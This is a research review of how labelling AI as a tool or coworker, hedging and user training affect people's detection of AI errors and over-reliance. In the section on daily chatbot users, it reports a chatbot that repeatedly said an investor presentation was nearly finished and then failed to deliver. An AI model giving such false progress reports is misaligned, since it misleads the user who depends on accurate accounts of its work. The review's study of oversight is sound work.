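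In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post, Heil (2026), who develops AI agents, reports that a later version of the paper calls the pattern a "hot potato" effect. In that version, the researchers point out that asking for a review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone". A manager could want such a record even with no particular doubt about the documents.

Whether the final documents would be worse depends on the second reviewer, whom the experiment did not include. A rough calculation is possible with 100 errors and the figures for organisations that list AI agents. Assume that managers who escalate miss as many errors as those who don't, and that the second reviewer finds 37 percent of whatever is left, the same share that managers found with the tool label:

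errors caught = caught by manager + share escalated × share found by second reviewer × errors left

AI tool: 37 + 0.50 × 0.37 × 63 ≈ 49

AI employee: 30 + 0.72 × 0.37 × 70 ≈ 49

The extra reviews would make up for the poorer checking, but 22 more managers in every 100 would have handed the job to a colleague. If the second reviewer also reads less carefully because an "AI employee" wrote the documents, and finds only 30 percent of the remaining errors, the total found falls to about 45. It would fall further if the errors the first reviewer missed are hard to find. Someone like Ruth may have nobody to pass her report to, so the relevant comparison for her is between finding 37 errors and finding 30.

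### How far to trust the subgroup

The researchers assigned the labels at random, including among managers whose organisations list AI agents on an organisation chart, so a difference between labels within that group can be an effect of what the managers read. But the researchers did not randomly choose which organisations listed AI, so they can't be sure that the chart is why these managers responded differently from other managers.

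Such organisations differ from the others in many ways. Thirty-one percent of them had more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17 percent of the others, and their managers were less senior. Wiles and colleagues checked whether using AI daily, working in the technology industry or working for a large firm produced the same pattern. None did, which makes these explanations less likely, but the researchers did not report a similar check for seniority.

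The survey question is also only a rough measure of how an organisation sees AI. Its wording, "org and/or work charts", includes workflow charts, which could show an AI agent as a step in a process without anyone thinking of it as a colleague. Of the managers who answered yes, 51 percent said their organisation presented AI as a teammate and 76 percent said it presented AI as a tool, so many of these organisations evidently do both.

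The group is also small. If 23 percent of the 813 managers belonged to it, it had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. The F1 results include fewer still, because about one manager in eight gave no review to score. The AI employee label's effect on F1 was 0.084 worse in organisations with AI agents on their charts than in the others, but the standard error was 0.039, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.16. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100, compared with about 4 in 1,000 for the escalation result, which is therefore considerably stronger. The evidence on accountability is weaker than either.

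The three-in-100 figure would be more convincing if the researchers had looked at only one outcome in one group of managers. The trial's public registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists error detection, escalation, confidence, views on how organisations should govern AI, and attitudes to adopting it. It doesn't mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. Heil writes that this way of dividing the managers was not the main one the researchers had registered. The more ways there are to divide a sample, the more likely one of them is to show an effect by chance. A new trial that recruited only managers from organisations with AI agents on their charts would be a much better test.

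The three introductions differed in more than the label. Finance managers in the tool group read the words "you used an AI tool" and learned that they had "recently started" using it. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had drafted the documents, had been on the team for six months and handled such work "like your other team members". Managers might check a tool closely because it is new, and check less closely when a system has apparently caused no trouble for six months. The words "you used" also make the manager responsible for the draft, while "ALEX-3 has drafted" does not.

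Alex, the human employee, had also been on the team for six months, and managers did not review his documents any worse. Time on the team is therefore unlikely to explain everything, unless people draw different conclusions from six months with a person than from six months with a machine. An experiment could isolate the label's effect by describing both the tool and the AI employee as six months old and saying in both cases that the manager had asked for the draft.

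The comparison with Alex also has a weakness. Wiles and colleagues report a separate analysis that measures the AI employee against the human employee instead of the tool. It lets the effect of the AI employee label vary with whether an organisation lists AI agents, but assumes that the effect of the human label does not. Under that assumption, changing the baseline only rearranges the same estimates. The extra effect in organisations with AI agents is −0.084 for F1 and 0.251 for escalation with either baseline, so the separate analysis adds no new evidence. The figures for the human employee in the table above come from a version without that assumption. They suggest that managers check a person's work more carefully than an AI employee's, but each group has so few people that the size of the gap is very uncertain.

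### Why reports of the effect differ

Accounts of the experiment differ on how much error detection fell. The March 2026 draft reports 16 percent, which is the fall in F1 (0.069 / 0.44), and Heil gives 17 percent for the later version. Boston Consulting Group's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) says that managers found "18% fewer errors". It summarizes a *Harvard Business Review* article by three of the researchers and a colleague at the firm.

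"Fewer errors" describes recall rather than F1. In the March draft, recall fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19 percent. The 18 percent figure is closer to this than to the fall in F1, but rounding alone doesn't explain the remaining difference. It may come from a slightly different analysis of the same data. The gap between 16 and 19 percent is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

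BCG's 18 percent figure almost certainly describes only the small group of managers whose organisations list AI agents, although BCG presents it as the result of a study of more than 1,200 managers. That many took the survey, but only 857 completed the experiment, and the researchers analysed the results of 813. BCG's summary also reports that individual accountability fell by 9 percentage points and the AI's share rose by 8. In the March draft, those changes apply only to that small group, and the changes in the whole sample were about 1.5 and 3 points.

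Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) likewise describes the effect as if it applied to managers in general. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) describes an experiment at companies with AI employees, but most of the managers worked for organisations that listed none on their organisation charts. HCAMag and Krass correctly limit the effect to organisations that already treat AI agents as staff. A manager at another organisation who reads the broader accounts could conclude that merely naming a chatbot will make people careless, which the experiment did not find.

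Rogelberg also reports that people in the AI employee group worried more about being replaced and had less trust in how their workplace would use AI. In the March draft, the label had no measurable effect on worries about job security. In the survey, managers whose leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate were more likely to have those worries and lower trust, but this was a correlation. Those leaders may also be the ones planning to cut jobs, which would worry people whatever the AI was called.

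### Robots and other machines as coworkers

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (2004), Pamela Hinds, Teresa Roberts and Hank Jones had people do a sorting and assembly task with a human, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot, introduced as a subordinate, a peer or a supervisor. People kept more responsibility for the task when they worked with the machinelike robot than with the humanlike one, especially when the machinelike robot was their subordinate.

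This fits the idea that people take more responsibility for work done with something that seems like a tool. But the two robots differed in appearance, so the result can't be attributed to a label. The result also concerns responsibility for a shared physical task, and a person who feels responsible for assembling parts may not be good at spotting a wrong total in a budget.

James Walliser and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of the label itself in a 2019 paper on teams of people and autonomous agents. Presenting an agent as a teammate instead of a tool made people feel better about the team but did not improve the team's performance. In a second experiment, performance improved after the team did an exercise to clarify roles and set goals.

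The experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues measured only attitudes. Of these experiments, only the one with ALEX-3 had people search finished documents for known errors, so the evidence that an agent label harms checking comes largely from about 190 managers whose organisations had already put AI on their organisation charts.

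## Human-like cues and over-reliance

A manager who overlooks an error in a budget accepts it without deciding to. At other times the user decides whether to trust the assistant. If Ruth sees that the draft has the second site opening in July but doesn't remember the actual month, she can believe the assistant or look it up.

Ruth sees the assistant as an agent, which could lead her to believe it. She may trust it as she would a capable colleague and feel awkward about checking every date. Omar sees it as a tool, but he could believe it too if he assumes that software doesn't get dates wrong. Their reactions should differ more clearly once they discover an error. Ruth knows that colleagues make mistakes, so she may forgive the assistant and go on believing it, while Omar may conclude that the tool doesn't work and stop using it.

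Trust ratings alone can't show whether human-like cues cause over-reliance, because how much people say they trust a system may not match how often they check its answers. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to count the wrong outputs that people accept, which many experiments on trust don't do.

### Forgiving a colleague, expecting perfection from a machine

The argument that human-like cues make users more forgiving of errors rests on the theory that people apply social rules to computers. If a system looks or talks like a person, users may expect it to make mistakes, as people do. One bad answer then surprises them little and tells them little about the next, so trust declines slowly. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports this pattern in three experiments in which advice from a computer, an avatar or a human gradually became less reliable. Trust held up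 better when the adviser was more human-like, especially under greater uncertainty. The differences largely disappeared when the agents also tried to repair trust in human ways.

The researchers call this "trust resilience". It is useful when a good adviser briefly performs badly, but when an adviser keeps getting worse, people who go on trusting it will accept more and more wrong advice.

The opposite expectation, that machines don't make mistakes, is known as the "perfect automation schema". Mary Dzindolet and colleagues used it in 2002 to explain the results of three experiments, in which nearly 275 students did a visual detection task with help from an automated or a human aid. In questionnaires the students favoured the automated aid, but during the task they were more likely to disregard it. Dzindolet argues that people expect an automated aid to be almost perfect, so its errors stand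 out and are easily remembered. They then underestimate how often it is right and rely on it too little.

Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann developed this idea in a 2007 review of trust in people and in automation. People see a human adviser as fallible but able to adapt, so an error may only mean that the adviser was tired. They expect a machine to do the same thing every time, so an error suggests a lasting defect.

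The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls a related belief the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are accurate and objective. Signs that a machine produced something can trigger this belief, and a user who applies the rule accepts the answer without weighing it. Because a chatbot writes like a person and is plainly a computer, social trust and the machine heuristic might well both influence a user in the same conversation.

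*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* divides the schema into high expectations and all-or-none thinking. High expectations could make a user accept too much at the start, and all-or-none thinking could make the same user give up after one failure. But that loss of trust protects users only once they have noticed an error, and a language model's errors are often hard to notice. If Omar spots one wrong answer in ten, he will on average accept nine before he spots the first:

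wrong answers accepted before the first one noticed = (1 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 9

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed the schema to explain why people underused a good aid. When errors are this hard to see, the same belief could lead people to rely too heavily on a bad one.

### What a visible mistake does

Later experiments don't fit either pattern neatly. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* repeated the procedure from *Almost Human* with 60 people, who guessed the meaning of 96 foreign words. They received recommendations from four agents (a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer), and the accuracy of the recommendations fell from 100 percent to 67.5, then 50, then 0. Trust declined differently from one agent to another, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. The sample is small, although each person judged all four agents, which makes the comparison more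 sensitive than one between separate groups.

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, who studied the perfect automation schema with a simulated X-ray task, report that there is also evidence against it. Other researchers have found "algorithm aversion", in which people abandon a simple algorithm after a minor mistake they would forgive in a person. Still others have found that people prefer algorithms to human judgement.

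With generative AI, the loss of trust looks gradual. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. It failed at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. A random price decided whether they got to use it. If their bid was at least as high as the price, they paid the price, not the bid. Under this rule it makes sense to bid what a try is worth:

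best bid = reward × chance of success

Someone who expected the tool to keep failing as often as it just had would bid 45 cents after one error (0.50 × 0.9), 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five. The actual averages were 27, 24 and 21 cents. People bid less to use the tool after more errors, but the average fell by 6 cents between one error and five, when the change in the tool's success rate would have justified a drop of 20.

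That hardly looks like all-or-none thinking, at least between one error and five. But bids were low even after a single error. Participants had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted their ability, or they may have been cautious with their money. The first error may also have caused most of the drop in bids, but everyone saw at least one, so there is no error-free group for comparison.

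The experiment also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. A person who can draw a hard diagram can draw an easy one, so someone who thinks of AI as human-like should find failures on easy diagrams more alarming. People bid 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, failures on easy diagrams did significantly more harm, so a study that used only the questionnaire would have reported an effect that the bids don't show.

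An exploratory analysis suggests that expectations still mattered to some users. Among people who had seen five failures on easy diagrams, those who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid 9 cents less than those who did so every week. Those who rarely followed AI may still have been surprised that a tool could manage the hard diagrams and fail the easy ones.

Trust also depends on the size of an error and on what people have heard about the system's competence. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) reports a University at Buffalo experiment in which more than 300 working adults read workplace scenarios. Some read that the AI was highly competent, and others read a neutral description. They then learned that it had made no errors, minor errors or major ones. Praise for the AI's competence raised trust and made people more forgiving of minor errors,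 but after a major error trust fell sharply whichever description they had read.

By this account, if an assistant has a good reputation, getting a month wrong in a donor report might do it little harm, while thanking a company that gave nothing could ruin that reputation. However, the participants learned about the errors from the scenario and didn't have to find them. In practice, minor errors are also easier to miss, so a reputation for competence could protect an assistant by making users both less likely to look for errors and more likely to forgive those they find.

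A reputation for competence can also backfire, as it did in the ratings of the "professional" travel bot. Madhavan and Wiegmann found a similar effect on behavior in a luggage-screening experiment, where they described advisers as experts or novices and as humans or machines. When advisers were right only 70 percent of the time, people became less willing to follow the automated "expert" than the human one. High expectations seem to make people react more strongly to errors when the expert is a machine.

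Outside the laboratory, people may go on using a system they don't trust. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Among people who felt that chatbots made them more capable, errors did little to change how they used them. One woman's chatbot said it would make a presentation for investors, told her several times that it was nearly finished, and failed ten hours before the meeting. She was furious but never considered giving up the chatbot.

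A medical student in the same study asked for investment advice and took a while to notice that the chatbot had invented a key figure. Discovering the error didn't make him more careful. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. He would presumably have given a low trust rating on a questionnaire, although he had accepted the invented figure at first. He used the chatbot because it was useful often enough, not because he forgave the error or had faith in machines.

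The study recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so it missed anyone who had quit after an error. Continued use also isn't the same as over-reliance, since some participants may have checked answers more after a bad experience.

### Telling people what the system is

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the agent and tool frames. People watched either no video or a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The researchers modelled the videos on Dennett's three stances. The machine video explained how the models generate text, the tool video explained what they are good for, and the companion video described them as social partners with intentions.

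Among 470 people in the first experiment, those who saw the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities than the others (2.76 against 2.40 on a seven-point scale). But those who saw the tool video trusted the models' outputs more (4.77 against 4.31 for the companion video). If social trust were the main danger, one would expect the companion video to have produced more trust than the tool video.

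The second experiment measured behaviour by asking another 604 people eight difficult two-choice factual questions, each after they read a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and people agreed with about 80 percent of those. Neither video measurably changed how often people agreed with Theta overall. The rate was 74.4 percent in the tool group, 76.6 percent in the companion group and 75.8 percent among people who saw no video. The tool video's advantage in trust ratings did not lead to more agreement, although the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points.

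The one exception was answers that contradicted themselves, as half of Theta's did. In one, divers could visit a sunken city, but the authorities had banned diving there. People accepted 62 percent of these answers, but only 57 percent if they had seen the machine video. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of AI as a machine may keep people vigilant. However, half of the self-contradictory answers were correct, so rejecting more of them also means rejecting more correct answers. The result shows that people who saw the machine video were more sensitive to contradictions, which is probably a good habit, but not that they accepted fewer errors. The video also taught them something about how language models work, so its effect may come from that knowledge instead of from presenting AI as a machine.

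Shorter messages may not change beliefs at all. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, varied whether a news story described AI in human or computational terms, and this had no effect on the mental capacities that 529 people attributed to ChatGPT.

Telling people about a system's motives had a much larger effect on trust ratings. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 310 people talked for about half an hour with an AI companion for mental health and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, each person read that the companion cared about them, would try to manipulate them, or had no motives. About half talked to an agent built on the language model GPT-3, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

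Users of the GPT-3 agent rated its trustworthiness at 5.13 out of 7 if they had read that it cared, 4.59 if they had read that it had no motives, and 3.81 if they had read that it was manipulative. The difference between the first and last groups is large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. People who had read that the agent cared also rated its advice as more effective (4.52, compared with about 3.6 in the other groups), so a claim about its warmth made it seem more competent. The statements made no difference with ELIZA, whose trustworthiness all three groups rated at about 2, presumably because half an hour of its stock replies dispelled any belief that it cared.

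MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a feedback loop in which people who believe the agent cares write more positively and get more positive replies, while suspicious people write more negatively and get more negative replies. The published data support the negative half better. When GPT-3 users thought the agent was manipulative, both their messages and its replies became more negative as the conversation went on. People who thought it cared did not become measurably more positive. Even the negative half alone complicates research on frames, because a user's belief can change the output as well as the user's judgement of it.

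MIT News also raises the worry that people who hear flattering descriptions of an AI system will follow its incorrect advice. That may be true, but nobody in this experiment had to act on advice.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

Developers can also change how the system talks about itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong; the fourth group had no AI system. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A control group saw the same answers without hedges. All participants could search the internet.

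First-person hedges lowered agreement with the system from 80.9 to 74.8 percent and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9 to 72.8 percent. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without the AI system did best, at 74.2 percent correct, which is less surprising given that the system was wrong half the time.

An exploratory analysis separates over-reliance from under-reliance. Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly when the system was wrong had given the same answer as the system.

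| Group and type of answer | Same wrong answer as the system | Wrong although the system was right |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges (control) | 67% | 12% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 56% | 8% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 48% | 11% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 67% | 5% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 52% | 17% |
| No AI system | 35% | 22% |

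The last row is a useful baseline. People in the control group gave the system's wrong answer 67 percent of the time, but 35 percent of people would have given it without any help, so the AI system accounts for about 32 percentage points.

When an answer contained a hedge, the impersonal version reduced over-reliance by 15 points and the first-person version by 8, but the impersonal version also made people reject 12 percent more of the right answers, compared with 3 percent more for the first-person version. The first-person group did better overall partly because its members were more careful even with answers that had no hedge, possibly because "I'm not sure" describes the speaker, whose limits also apply to the next answer, while "it's not clear" describes the question. When the researchers asked why the system expressed doubt, 21 percent of the first-person group pointed to the system's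 limitations, compared with 7 percent of the impersonal group. However, the figures in the table are estimates from separate statistical models, and each group had only about 100 people.

The word "I" did not make the system seem more human. Human-likeness was rated 3.00 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.07 without hedges. Beliefs about the system's trustworthiness also barely changed (3.86 and 3.90), although people became less willing to use it again. Measuring only those beliefs would have missed the improvement in accuracy. People also overreported how often they checked sources. They said they had read the linked sources for about two-thirds of the answers but clicked on a link for only about a third.

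First-person wording can also increase reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer after different opening phrases. The rate was 4 percent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 percent for "I would answer it's", 88 percent for "I'm sure it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". All four phrases are in the first person, so the differences come from the confidence they express. When an answer has no such phrase, people may infer how confident the assistant is. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people judged how confident humans and AI systems were in their choices, and their judgements depended on how accurate they believed each one to be.

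A hedge is only useful if it tends to appear on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues placed theirs at random, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong. Over time, users might learn to ignore such hedges. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which also used medical questions, some participants noticed that the AI's stated certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers and became less willing to rely on it. Others never checked, saying "AI was enough". Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges to designers, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with actual users.

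Average effects may also conceal differences between age groups. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared "I" with "The system", and text with text plus speech, among 1,530 American adults. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, scored consistently lower than the others under both manipulations.

### Intelligence, feelings and advice

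People can attribute a mind to an AI system without thinking it is good at its job. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) separated beliefs about intelligence, such as memory and planning, from beliefs about experience, such as fear and happiness. The study's 410 American participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for each from 1 to 100, with averages of 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

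The participants also decided 40 times which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62 percent of the time, about as often as the participants were without help. When the advice differed from their own answer, they switched 58 percent of the time.

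People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent switched more often. For someone who credited it with almost no feelings, each 10-point increase in perceived intelligence was associated with about 3 percentage points more switching. People who credited it with more feelings switched somewhat less often. Those who thought it might be conscious were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice (a correlation of −0.10), yet they reported more trust in its advice in general (0.25). Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which human-likeness also affected people's reported trust more than their behavior.

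These are correlations, so they don't show that believing ChatGPT is intelligent makes people follow it. Someone who already likes to follow ChatGPT may call it intelligent for that reason. Switching alone isn't over-reliance, because some of the advice was right. Participants' accuracy hardly changed, from 62.7 percent before the advice to 63.1 percent after it. The task gave no feedback on whether the answers were right, so participants were shown no errors that they could forgive or that could reduce their trust. They switched about as often in the second half as in the first.

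The negative link with feelings seems to conflict with the experiment on motives, in which a "caring" agent earned more trust. The tasks may explain the difference. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased when they want a fact, but see its capacity for emotion as an advantage when they want advice about relationships or mental health. This would also fit the finding that people trusted outputs more after the tool video than after the companion video. Ruth might trust a warm assistant to write to a bereaved donor but be no more willing to accept its meal total.

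Perceived competence pushes users more consistently towards accepting a system's answers, whether the perception comes from their own beliefs or from the system's confident wording. However, a system with a reputation for competence loses more trust after a serious error. That could eventually reduce over-reliance, but only among users who notice the error.

The effect of humanness is harder to assess than that of warmth or competence, because designers and researchers rarely change humanness alone. "I'm not sure" sounds human and less competent, "I am certain" sounds human and more competent, and calling a system a companion suggests that it is warm and has a mind. None of these experiments both varied the three qualities separately and counted the wrong answers people accepted before and after a visible mistake. If users accept more errors from an assistant after its maker gives it a name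 and a friendly voice, the cause could be greater perceived warmth, competence or humanness.

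## Does knowing how the system works improve oversight?

It may be hard to change whether Ruth sees her assistant as a colleague or a tool, but someone could teach her how it works. She now has only a functional model, meaning she knows how to use the assistant but not how it works inside. Experiments suggest that whether a lesson would help her catch more errors depends on what she learns. Knowing where a system goes wrong can help people considerably, but knowing how it works inside sometimes doesn't help at all.

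### Teaching people how a radio station picks songs

The case for teaching users goes back to AuPair, an internet radio service that recommended music, which Kulesza and colleagues built in 2012. Their 62 participants, only one of whom had any background in computer science, used it for five days. They started a station by naming an artist, then corrected it by rating songs, saying that a song was "too mellow", or telling the station to prefer or avoid certain words.

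Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on using AuPair. A randomly chosen half had another 15 minutes on how it selected songs. They learned, for example, that AuPair judges two artists to be similar if people describe them in similar words, and that it weights these words with a measure called tf-idf. In its usual form, this is

weight of a word = how often descriptions of the artist use it × log (number of artists / number of artists described with it)

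AuPair's library had about 5,300 artists. Suppose that people describe 2,650 of them with the word "oldies" and only 53 with "Merseybeat". The logarithm of the total number of artists divided by the number described with the word is then about 0.7 for "oldies" and 4.6 for "Merseybeat". The rarer word therefore changes the station much more, and a listener who knows this can write a better correction.

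The longer tutorial taught people how AuPair worked. They scored higher on the six comprehension questions than those given the short tutorial, straight after the tutorial and again five days later. People given the short tutorial knew no more after using AuPair than before, but their confidence that they understood it rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

It is less clear that the knowledge led to better playlists. People who had the longer tutorial were not significantly more satisfied with theirs, and a high score on the final questions did not predict satisfaction either. But people whose scores rose most between day one and day five were more likely to say that adjusting the station had been worth the effort. They also tended to be more satisfied with the result, although this link fell just short of statistical significance. Improvement in scores explained only 6 or 7 percent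 of the variation in these ratings.

The researchers did not control whose understanding improved, so liking their stations could also have led people to experiment more and learn from it. Kulesza and colleagues argue against this. Among people with the longer tutorial, those who adjusted their stations more also improved more (correlation 0.39), but the others showed no such link (0.01). If experimenting alone had taught people how AuPair worked, it should have done so in both groups. With only about 30 people in each group, however, two correlations could differ by this much by chance about 13 times in 100. The experiment shows that half an hour is enough to teach people how such a system works, and it gives weaker evidence that knowing this helps them correct it.

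### Knowing where the errors are

Someone checking an AI system's work needs to know which outputs to doubt. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". They distinguish a user's understanding of how the system works from their understanding of when it errs, and they studied the second.

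To see why this knowledge is valuable, suppose that an AI system processes 100 items and makes errors on 20 of them. A reviewer has time to check 25 and recognises an error whenever they check the item. If all 20 errors fall within a recognisable group of 25 items, such as those involving dates, the reviewer can check that group and catch every one. A reviewer who doesn't know about the group and checks 25 items at random will catch, on average,

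25 × 20 / 100 = 5 errors

Both reviewers do the same amount of work, and neither needs to know anything about the inside of the system.

Bansal and colleagues tested how people learn an error boundary with a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours pass along an assembly line. A simulated AI system called Marvin judges whether each object is defective. The player can accept Marvin's judgement, which earns 4 cents if it is right and costs 16 cents if it is wrong, or have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays only when

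4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.8

Players can't see whether an object is defective, so they can earn money only by learning when Marvin fails. Most got better at this with practice. In one player's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and realised that colour didn't matter only after several more mistakes.

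Players earned less when the rule behind Marvin's errors was more complicated, for example when Marvin failed on both red squares and small circles, and when the objects had more features. They found unreliable rules even harder. When Marvin was wrong about 85 percent of the objects in a group and 15 percent of those outside it, only about half of the players chose correctly, and they hardly improved over time. Even these results may be too favourable, because the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, and some of them may have tried and failed to learn the rule. The game also told players immediately whether they had been right, whereas Ruth may never find out that a date she accepted was wrong.

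A user's knowledge of an error boundary can also go out of date. Suppose an update fixes all 20 errors in the group of 25 but causes 10 new ones elsewhere. The system is now more accurate, with 10 errors instead of 20. But a reviewer who still checks only the old group will miss all 10, whereas before the update they caught every error. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which updates that made the AI more accurate made people and AI perform worse together for this reason.

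People who know what makes a system fail can sometimes avoid those conditions. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers had sabotaged the AI so that it would stop fighting under certain conditions. For example, it stopped when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who worked this out could lure enemies out of that corner before switching the AI on.

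A developer can also tell users where a system fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had 225 people classify hotel reviews as real or fake, satellite images by landscape, or birds by species. Each person judged 30 items alone, with suggestions from a simulated AI, or with the same suggestions plus warnings on ten items of a kind the AI often got wrong. Seven of the AI's eight errors were among those ten.

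On the reviews and the birds, people who had both suggestions and warnings were more accurate than people working alone. They were not more accurate on the satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90 percent of the time. The warnings helped most with two similar woodpeckers. The AI's suggestions had led people to confuse these birds more often than people working alone did, and the warnings undid this. Cabrera and colleagues attribute another part of the gain to people relying more on the AI when there was no warning. This was sensible because the AI was right on about 95 percent of those items.

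The warnings did not make people more accurate on the hotel reviews that carried them. The researchers think people knew the AI was probably wrong but couldn't tell whether the review was fake. Yet a review could only be genuine or fake, so people warned that the AI was right about such reviews 20 percent of the time could have been right 80 percent of the time by always choosing the opposite answer. People evidently need to know what to do about a likely error as well as where to expect it. A warning about dates would help Ruth because she can look them up in her notes, but a warning that the assistant often misjudges what donors care about would leave her to work that out herself.

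### More understanding and more errors

Rismani and colleagues ran the most direct test of users' structural knowledge of a writing assistant, and they did not expect the result. They had 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools each write a cover letter for a customer service job. The assistant, a modified version of a research program called CoAuthor, offered up to five ways to continue the text whenever the writer pressed Tab. Writers could also type instructions into a separate box to steer these suggestions.

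Before using the assistant, 24 people watched a functional video of about four minutes on how to use it. The other 24 watched a structural video of about nine minutes, which also explained that a language model generates a list of suggestions, which the program then filters, and how the writer's text and instructions influence them. The program then planted an error in two of every five suggestions, such as a wrong word that resembled the right one or a verb that didn't agree with its subject. The researchers chose language errors because they are easy to fix and most people agree on what counts as one.

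They predicted that the structural group would write letters with fewer errors. That group understood the assistant better, correctly answering an average of 6.1 of 7 questions, compared with 5.2 for the functional group. But its letters contained 0.67 standard deviations more errors, as counted by Grammarly, a program that checks grammar, spelling and punctuation. The functional group averaged about 5 errors in a 300-word letter. If the number of errors varied about equally within each group, the structural group averaged about 7.

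| Measure | Functional video | Structural video |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that were flawed | 15% | 23% |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Requests for suggestions per 300 words | 21 | 22 |
| Share of the letter that people wrote themselves | 61% | 58% |
| How easy the assistant was to use (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4.4 |

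Relative to the length of their letters, the structural group accepted more flawed suggestions than the other group. They were still selective, though. Of the suggestions they accepted, 23 percent were flawed, compared with the roughly 40 percent expected if they had chosen at random, since 40 percent of all suggestions contained a planted error. In interviews, people in both groups said they had noticed errors. Some avoided the flawed suggestions, while others accepted them and then removed the mistake.

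The groups behaved alike in most other ways. They asked for suggestions about equally often and edited the ones they accepted to a similar extent. Two of the researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no significant differences. The researchers also sorted all 315 instructions by type and found no difference between the groups. They did see a modest difference in detail, but only in a few cases. Some people in the structural group wrote fuller instructions, such as asking the assistant to stress their experience in higher education and mental health, while people in the functional group tended to write short ones such as "highlight digital skills".

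The evidence for the extra errors is tentative. The comparison of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The difference in the share of flawed suggestions was not statistically significant. In a pilot with eight people, the result was reversed. Flawed suggestions made up 22 percent of those accepted in the functional group and 11 percent in the structural group. A pilot that small is weak evidence, but the researchers used it to decide how many people they needed for the main experiment.

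Language skills could also explain part of the result. Sixteen people in the functional group were native speakers of English, compared with ten in the structural group. When Rismani and colleagues took this into account, the difference in flawed suggestions accepted per word was no longer significant. They did not report the same check for the errors that Grammarly counted. Language skills may matter more there, because people had written more than half of each letter themselves, so some of the errors must have been their own.

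The result is therefore much stronger evidence against a large benefit than it is evidence of harm. If understanding how the assistant worked had made people much better at catching its errors, the structural group should have done better despite these problems, unless the imbalance in language skills or the longer video hid the benefit.

### Why knowledge helped in one case and not the other

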